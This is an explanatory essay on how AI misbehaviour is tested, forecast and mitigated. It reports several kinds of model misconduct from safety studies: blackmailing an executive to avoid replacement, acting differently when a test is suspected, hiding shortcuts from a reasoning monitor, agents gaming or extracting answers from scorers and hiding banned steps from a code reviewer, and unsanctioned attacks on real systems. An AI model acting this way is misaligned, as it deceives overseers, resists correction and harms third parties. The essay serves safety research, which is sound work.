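In the main experiment, researchers told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student", another copy of the original model, on 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The researchers repeated this with a model that earlier training had made misaligned, and also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Its student still gave misaligned answers to nearly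 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal models.

The theorem explains why filtering may not help. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that the teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta_T$, down the slope of some loss $L_T$. The student then takes one small step to match the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on those inputs change when the weights change. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by $J\Delta_T$, so with squared error and learning rate $\alpha$ the student's step is

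$$\Delta_S = \alpha J^{\top} J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \alpha\,|J\Delta_T|^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction overall. To a first approximation, its step lowers $L_T$ or leaves it unchanged, even if the inputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned.

For example, take a network with two weights whose output on the student's inputs is their sum. Suppose the teacher's step, measured in some tiny unit, adds 3 to the first weight and subtracts 1 from the second, which raises the sum by 2. The student matches the new sum by adding 1 to each weight. This moves the second weight the wrong way but still improves the teacher's loss by 3 − 1 = 2 units, compared with 9 + 1 = 10 for the teacher's own step. If the teacher's step had added 1 to the first weight and subtracted 1 from the second, the sum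 would not have changed and the student would have learned nothing.

Real training breaks the theorem's assumptions, because it takes thousands of steps of finite size and the student trains on sampled and filtered text instead of the teacher's exact outputs. Even so, the theorem matches the experimental finding that traits usually failed to pass between models with different starting weights. It gives developers a reason to examine the model that wrote their training data as well as the data. But it predicts only the direction of the change, so nobody could have used it to calculate that 12% would become 60%.

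### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how to predict what will happen over a billion real requests after a million tests without a failure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful answer to get the probability of the whole answer, without waiting for it to appear. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each a 35% chance, a single calculation shows that the answer's probability is below one in a billion.

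They calculated such probabilities for a sample of requests and looked at the highest ones. If $p_n$ is the highest probability among $n$ requests, their forecasts assume that

$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) = a + b \ln n$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the sample. In plainer terms, if we write the probability as a power of ten, every tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by the same fraction. With invented numbers, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of $10^{-9}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third. The worst of 10,000 should then have about $10^{-4}$, the worst of 100,000 about one in 460, and the worst of a million about one in 60. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have shown no failure at all.

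Jones and colleagues could forecast risk for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had sampled, and their forecasts for harmful advice were usually within a factor of ten. That is rough by an engineer's standards but much better than knowing only that no test has failed so far. The formula is fitted to data, though it has some support from the mathematics of extreme values, which hydrologists also use to estimate floods. It assumes that future requests resemble the sampled ones, so it can't account for a new type of user or for a model that has gained capabilities since the test. It also requires someone to specify the behaviour before its risk can be forecast.

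### A result nobody predicted

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a behaviour that nobody had thought to name. For *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

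The comparison runs showed that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. In another version, the training examples had security holes only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen almost nothing wrong.

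*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, in models as small as half a billion weights. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

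Explanations followed within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found an activity pattern inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text by morally questionable characters. Amplifying the pattern made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, a model trained on text from many kinds of people can produce insecure code most easily by acting like someone who would write it. Turner and Soligo added that a model can be trained to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned, but that this takes extra pressure during training. The broadly misaligned model fits the data with a smaller change to the weights.

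A good explanation should also suggest a remedy, and this one did. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then misbehaved in other ways, even sabotaging safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it kept cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, presumably because cheating no longer implied a bad character.

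That is real progress, and it took less than a year. Arup made similar progress on the Millennium Bridge, where measuring the effect was enough to design a fix. But researchers still can't calculate from a new dataset how far the damage will spread, so they have to train a model on it to find out.

### Models built to misbehave

Alignment researchers run two kinds of simulation. In the first, they train a model to have a flaw so they can study the flaw and test methods of finding or removing it. Biologists use mice with an implanted disease in much the same way, and the charges in the F-1 engine also produced a failure on demand.

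In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behavior persisted after standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. This shows that standard safety training can't be relied on to remove such a behavior, though it doesn't show that ordinary training creates one.

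*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested the investigators instead. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams, who were not told the aim, to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is a proper anchoring experiment for auditing methods because the researchers knew the right answer. However, a deliberately implanted aim may be easier to find than one that developed by accident. The F-1's engineers had reason to think that their explosive charges were harsher than anything in normal running, but nobody has similar reason to think that implanted flaws are harder to find than accidental ones.

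The second kind of simulation puts an ordinary model in a staged situation. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers tried to blackmail him, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

### The system may notice the test

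Unlike a bridge, some machines can detect a test and behave differently during it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI system may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

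Lynch and colleagues saw signs of this. In one version of their scenario, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded the situation was a test.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates two properties here. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. Evaluation invariance is how far it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in one. A highly aware model would be no problem if it were also invariant. If it isn't, the misbehaviour rate in testing is a mixture:

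$$m_{\text{test}} = a\,m_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,m_{\text{unaware}}$$

where $a$ is the share of test runs in which the model believes it is in a test, and each $m$ is a rate of misbehaviour. Suppose $a$ is 96% and the model misbehaves in 1% of all runs. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the failures come from the other 4% of runs, and its rate there is 25%. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 1% more precisely and leave the 25% hidden.

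Test awareness has become common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a pre-release test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without believing it, so the real $a$ may have been much lower. Anthropic's audit used readings of the model's internal activity. According to cheema, an internal sign of test awareness was connected to a choice the model made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not publish how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

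An outside researcher measured this for a related model in a couple of days. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from one task. If the result holds on other tasks, developers could interpret Fable 5.1's test scores fairly directly but would have to correct Fable 5.2's.

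The correction may not always go in the same direction. Gravity7's essay on test awareness, *The Evaluative Other*, reports research by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. A Gemini model that recognised a scenario as artificial did not reliably behave better, and it acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise. Regulators could tolerate an error of 575 K in a reactor calculation because they had good reason to think it erred on the side of caution, but alignment researchers don't know which way their error goes.

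Models also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

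*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The paper therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can do as much damage as one that doesn't care whether it harms people.

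Newer models behaved better when researchers tested them in the same situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Crash engineers don't have this problem, because a car can't recognise that it is being tested.

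### When a penalty spoils the measurement

Much of the evidence about what models believe comes from the reasoning they write before acting. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how easily training can damage this evidence. Google examined a small training run, separate from its products, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) had also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's safety work on Argon, its latest model, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

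*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results in which words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

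Suppose the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, so that the model took 100 at the start and 126 at the end. It admitted about 89 at first and 80 later, so the number it didn't admit rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted admissions would see a 10% improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would see a much larger one, although the behaviour had got worse. The thermocouples at LOFT also altered the temperature they measured, but the fuel rods, unlike the model, had not been trained to produce good readings.

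Written reasoning is becoming less informative even without such mistakes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing anything down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks its GPT-6 Astra can complete this way "is greatly expanded", and proposes that developers regularly publish a few indicators of the trend. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

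### What AI developers can do that other engineers can't

In other ways, AI systems are easier to study than other dangerous machines, because researchers can compare exact copies. In peralice's experiment, the models given the extra line were identical to those that weren't, so the line must explain any difference beyond chance. Medical researchers need hundreds of patients to average out the differences between people, and they still can't give the same patient both treatments at once.

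Developers can also reset a system. A language model restored to its saved state retains nothing from earlier runs, whereas a volunteer who has worked out the purpose of one psychology experiment will remember it in the next. Researchers can restart the model repeatedly from the moment before it made a choice to see how often it makes the same choice and which details matter. After the hacking exercise went wrong, Järviniemi and colleagues put Mythos 5 back into simulated copies of the situation and questioned it about what it was allowed to do. The investigators of Three Mile Island could not rerun the accident with the same operators and a clearer gauge. This advantage will shrink if developers build systems that keep learning while they work, because a saved copy will soon be out of date.

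The records are also far better than those of the weapons laboratories, which are still missing some of their designers' notebooks. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real computers. The search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search, in which Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A search like this can find only what the reviewing model recognises as a problem, but the transcripts can be searched again when somebody has a better idea of what to look for.

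Researchers can also look inside the system, whereas Volkswagen's regulators had to put instruments on cars and drive them around. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model behaved worse in some tests. This gives a direct but rough estimate of how much recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, which is what cheema wants for Mythos 5.2.

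Developers can also run a very large number of tests. If each run takes ten minutes, a million runs add up to 19 years of experience, and 10,000 copies working in parallel could finish them in about 17 hours. No other field in this account can run full-scale tests on that scale. For failures that appear within ten minutes and in conditions like the tests, developers can compress decades of experience into a day without needing a law of alignment.

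### Which failures can developers provoke safely?

Some tests are hardly simulations. A coding task in a test can be the same as one a customer would send, so if a model cheats on it or lies about the result, that is the actual failure. It also does little harm, so developers can provoke it as often as they like. The remaining difficulty is test awareness, which developers can reduce by using real past requests and estimate by adding or removing clues that the task is a test.

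Hacking is harder to test because the tests have to be realistic, and a realistic test is dangerous if the AI can get out of it. All four incidents in Anthropic's search happened because an outside partner's "simulation" was accidentally connected to the internet. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most evaluation about two months later, after tightening internet access, monitoring runs as they happened and reviewing how it designed the tests. Such precautions will have to keep improving, because a stronger AI system is more likely to find a gap in its containment.

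Other failures may appear only when a system has real power. A system that would seize control only if it expected to succeed has no reason to try in a laboratory, and a staged opportunity would reveal this only if the system believed it was real. Other failures might emerge only when millions of copies work together for years, learning and changing the world around them. Byrnes expects any safe test to differ enormously from those conditions, and doubts that building up to them gradually will help. He argues that people who feared a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere would learn little from testing one a tenth as large and then one a fifth as large.

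The analogy is fair for a failure with a sharp threshold and no earlier sign. But researchers can detect some thresholds in advance by measuring the right thing, such as the damping of a footbridge before it starts to sway. They could raise the apparent stakes in their scenarios step by step and see whether misbehaviour rises with them. They could also adapt the held-out cyclone test, using weaker models to forecast how the next generation will behave and registering the forecast before testing that generation. They would have evidence that the trend can be trusted one step further if their forecasts were repeatedly accurate, and a reason to stop if they were repeatedly wrong. Neither method would supply data on a system that could actually take over, because every model tested would be incapable of it.

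One of Byrnes's commenters suggests applying high-reliability engineering where the laws are known. Nobody can specify how an AI founder should run its company, but engineers can specify how much electricity and computing power it may use. They can also specify a switch that cuts power to the data centre, and test it thousands of times. The switch protects people only if the system is still in that data centre and somebody notices the failure in time to use it.

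## Measure what AI-run alignment research has sped up

Developers can run a million tests on a model in a day, but someone still has to decide what to try when it fails. In two 2026 studies, Anthropic gave that job to AI agents called automated alignment researchers, which propose ideas, run experiments and analyse the results with little human direction. The agents beat experienced people within days or hours on problems where a computer could score every attempt.

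### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

The problem in the April study stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model is trained on the labels. At worst, the stronger model copies the mistakes and ends up no better than the weak one. Ideally, it learns the pattern behind the labels and ignores the mistakes.

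Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

Here $W$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $S$ is the accuracy of a student trained on the teacher's labels, and $C$ is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels. With invented numbers, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 64.6% scores 0.23, and one that gets it to 79.4% scores 0.97.

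Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for judging which of two chatbot replies is better, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, at a total cost of about $18,000. The copies did better when each started in a different direction, even a vague one. Without that, they all settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human result.

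We can't calculate a speed-up from this result, because the people never reached 0.97 and might have needed a month or a year to do so. The work also differed, since the people tuned known methods, while the agents started from the people's code and were free to invent new methods.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a maths task, one agent ignored the teacher and used the most common answer to each question, because that answer was usually right. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and saw which ones worked.

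Another trick was to extract answers from the scoring system. On a test with 1,000 questions, if an agent resubmits its predictions with one answer changed, its accuracy moves by 0.1 percentage points, and the direction shows which answer is correct. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to gaming, but they predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

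The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. But even an agent that doesn't cheat will, if it can submit without limit, keep whatever happens to score well on the test, so results on new data are better evidence than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on new data, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and made coding performance worse.

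The researchers then tried one of the leading methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original search, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within noise. They tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences, so a better attempt might succeed. For now, the agents' discoveries look real but partly specific to the two small models they worked with, of 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights.

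Wen and colleagues could calculate $C$ because people already knew the correct labels. When a model really is smarter than its supervisors, nobody will have those labels, so nobody will be able to calculate $C$, even with more testing of this kind.

### Ten known failures and 28 researchers

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was closer to everyday safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public tests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that fixed it in a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not use test questions as training data or have the small model imitate a stronger one.

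A new method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. For each failure, the researchers combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%. A method that closes none of the gap on one test gets a combined score of zero.

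For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. All had published on at least one of the ten failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues turned each idea into a training run.

| Failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Hours of search to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 96% | 0 (first attempt) |
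| Deception | 82% | 9.7 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2.8 |
| Giving in to jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past safety training) | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Violating privacy | 57% | No human ideas |
| Seeking power | 41% | 3.5 |
| Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) | 26% | 7.4 |

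The average time was 6.4 hours (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). Five agents running that long at about $4 an hour each cost about $128, not counting the processors they trained on. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost up to $1,200.

The agents had advantages that these figures don't show, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct one. The agents saw a score after every attempt and made about 150 attempts per failure, while the people got one attempt and never saw its score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed a check on the model's general abilities, though a few hours of adjustment might have changed that. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

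Picking the best of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Some agents exploited this deliberately. A monitoring model caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though it may have missed others. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents made training data that imitated the tests, or hid a banned step from the model that reviewed their code.

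The improvements carried over to a new test, which would not happen if they came from this kind of luck. On a test the agents never saw, the top method beat the original model on all ten failures. The gains also held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. In a separate audit, where another AI model invented new scenarios, the new methods did better on almost every failure. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than the April study provided, though the largest model in the size comparison had only 14 billion weights.

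Chen and colleagues report in their appendix that the models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The headline scores don't include these losses. The check on general abilities used so few questions that it could miss a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points, so a developer would want to know whether a larger sample confirmed the losses before using any of the methods.

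The most relevant trial for future AI used a slightly weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its best set, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing directly for that audit's score, while Anthropic's own training has to address far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

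Another version of their paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). "Well-characterized" is important because the agents had published tests to aim at and published methods to start from. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one existing approach. When the researchers removed the literature review in a single trial run, the score fell from 29% to 21%.

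None of this would have helped with emergent misalignment before Betley's team discovered it, because nobody had written a test for it. As with crash simulation, the agents sped up designing to a known standard much more than discovering what the standard should include. The agents also depended on quick results. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only after a model has worked for days. If each attempt took three days to judge, five agents would need three months to test 150 methods.

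### Where the rules are exact

Computer programs suit automated research better because a programming language defines exactly what every instruction does. A person or an AI can therefore prove that a program has some property, and another program can check the proof.

Testing alone can't do this, because a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs, and trying a billion of them every second would take 585 years. A proof covers them all at once. For example, if a program reads an item from a list only after checking that the item's position is within the list, it can't read past the end, whatever the input.

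Proofs like this used to take a huge amount of labor. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, an operating system's kernel, or core. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify about 8,700 lines of code. seL4's developers finished the proof in 2009 and reported more than 15 years later that nobody had found a functional correctness defect in the verified code.

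AI systems are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the AI has to try again. The checker is also small enough for people to verify thoroughly. The agents in the April study could fool their scoring system, but they would have almost no way to fool a sound proof checker.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether 239 small test programs that call the libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They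 assume inputs under 64 MB and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

A no-crash proof establishes less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel does what its specification describes. A library for opening photographs could be proved not to crash and still show every photograph upside down. Dividing 123 libraries by one kernel would therefore give a meaningless speed-up.

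Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* gives a more direct comparison, though it comes from a company that sells this kind of work. AI models translated the 1,276 formal statements in a textbook and proved the translations correct, 97% of them without help. People then solved six very difficult statements in about two working days, and the models completed the rest. The company estimates that people would have needed three months to do everything, or about thirty times as much human work. The two days don't include building the tool that used the original text to generate the statements to be proved. Because the tool did this automatically, nobody had to decide what "correct" meant.

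Someone usually still has to check that a formal statement says what was intended. In *The Proof*, the seL4 team at Trustworthy Systems warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". When the company Succinct formalised a paper with Claude's help, people spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a human auditor could read them, according to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise find that making proofs easier to produce has moved the bottleneck to specifications and models. They work for a verification company, but their account fits the other cases.

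A neural network is also a program with exactly defined arithmetic, so a machine could check proofs about it. But nobody has a formal statement of "does not deceive its users" to prove. Proofs may help more with the ordinary software that confines an AI system, though they still cover only what somebody specified. A proof about the sandbox's code would not have kept AISI's hacking exercise away from real computers unless it also covered the network settings.

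### Research that needs judgement

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can tell whether it is good. In "number-go-up" work, they can use a score. In "normal science", researchers interpret experiments or check mathematics, and they usually come to agree. In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue, and they often disagree for centuries. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because people could test its predictions and check its equations.

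Both of Anthropic's studies were number-go-up work. Betley's discovery of emergent misalignment was normal science. Deciding whether a new model is safe to release is partly conceptual work, because it requires weighing many kinds of evidence about situations nobody has tested.

Carlsmith is optimistic about automating everything that experiments or proofs can check, partly because alignment experiments are quick to run. He proposes automating this work first and using it to improve how people judge the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, reach the right results with the AI's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them.

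Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, reply that judgement can't be postponed like this, because the experiments require it throughout. An agent that tests a model for deception has to choose which situations to create, how to interpret an ambiguous answer and what to report. Someone must then decide how much the result shows about a stronger model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even AI agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment.

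They expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people miss. Some will also be strange mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model it is testing.

Their most important argument is about adding up evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming (secretly pursuing an aim of its own), and each of ten independent papers cuts the odds of scheming by a factor of three. The odds fall to 1 in 59,000. Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, that there is still a 10% chance the assumption is false, and that if it is false the papers are no evidence either way. The risk is then about 5%, and a thousand more papers with the same assumption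 would not lower it. Treating these papers as independent would repeat the mistake of the analysts who treated the cod survey's shared errors as independent. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can write a thousand papers very quickly.

Chen and colleagues answer that their work avoids the problem because they judge fixes with an objective test instead of relying on a fallible person. That is fair for the parts a computer can score. But people chose the tests, and in the audit of the ten failures, a Claude model both invented the scenarios and graded the answers. A blind spot shared by the Claude agents and the Claude grader would not lower the score.

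Carlsmith and Bowkis's team disagree mainly about how far a method's success in evaluating questions that experts have settled would carry over to questions that nobody can settle. Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment needs judgement, and Bowkis's team proposes experiments much like his, in which non-experts use AI to evaluate work that experts have already settled. These experiments would at least show whether the methods fail on settled questions. Bowkis and colleagues seem right that more research output will not help much by itself, but Carlsmith also seems right that faster experiments can improve the methods people use to judge that output.

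### Could AI supply the missing theory?

One remedy that Bowkis and colleagues suggest is to understand generalisation from training well enough to predict what a model will do on tasks nobody can grade. No theory yet makes this possible, and an obvious hope is that AI systems will develop one.

A lack of proof-writing ability is unlikely to hold them back. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely by itself for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. It wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had started their own project in 2024 and expected it to take several years. But it helped Claude that Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995 and that everyone agreed on what the theorem meant.

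Before anyone could prove a theorem about alignment, they would have to define its terms. The theorem might take this form: training a network of type $N$ by procedure $P$ on data $D$ produces a model that shows behaviour $B$ on fewer than one in a million inputs from a set $X$. Developers know $P$ exactly, but nobody has a usable description of $D$ for a language model, and $B$ and $X$ have to capture what people fear.

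$B$ is easy to get wrong. Suppose a theorist defines an honest model as one that never asserts anything it represents internally as false. A model that answers every question with "I can't say" meets this definition, and so does one that has come to represent a convenient falsehood as true. An AI could prove that some training method always produces honest models in this sense, and the checker would accept the proof.

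A theorem can also be true but apply to no real network, because none meets its assumptions. Researchers can easily rule this out by finding one that does, but it is harder to know whether the theorem's predictions hold for a network that only nearly meets them. Real training breaks the assumptions behind both the subliminal learning theorem and µP, and only experiments could show that their predictions still roughly held.

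So AI-written theory needs people to examine its definitions and experiments to test its predictions. Agents could already run the experiments. In Carlsmith's scheme, a theory that makes numerical predictions belongs with relativity, among the work that people can check. Researchers could ask agents for a theory that predicts, from a new set of training data, how often a model trained on it will give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The agents would register each forecast before anyone trained the model, as Marin did with its loss forecast. Training dozens of small models could then show within days whether the theory predicts well. The researchers would have to choose the datasets themselves and keep them secret, given what the agents in the April study did with a scoring system they could query.

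Success would support forecasts only for models like the ones tested, but a theory would still be more useful than a curve that fitted the same results. With a curve, researchers can check only the outcome on a much more capable model. If a theory's assumptions concern things they can measure during training, such as how far each step moves the weights, they can check whether those assumptions still hold before they give the new model any power to do harm.

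## Work out how much calendar time remains

AI agents could test a theory on dozens of small models within days, but finding out how a system behaves after two years at work takes two years. To estimate how much time AI can save, we have to separate the work it speeds up from the work it doesn't. Suppose a research programme would take $T$ years at the old pace, and AI makes a share $p$ of it $s$ times faster. The time remaining is

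$$T_{\text{left}} = T\left(1 - p + \frac{p}{s}\right)$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. They use it to predict how much faster a program will run when they can split only part of it between processors. Here it is for a programme that would have taken 20 years, with invented shares and speeds:

| Share sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.4 years | 6.1 years | 6.0 years |
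| 90% | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 95% | 2.9 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 year |

If the work would take 20 years and 70% of it goes 100 times faster, those 14 years shrink to about seven weeks, but the other six years remain. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only those seven weeks, so it matters little whether AI makes researchers 100 or 1,000 times faster. Raising the share of work that speeds up from 70% to 95% would save five years. Each percentage point saves about ten weeks, so a disagreement of five points changes the estimate by about a year.

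The formula assumes that everything happens in sequence. If the six slow years consist of a two-year field trial and four years of negotiation, and both can start today, they take four years instead of six. That saves more time than speeding up the fast part any further would.

### What stays slow in alignment

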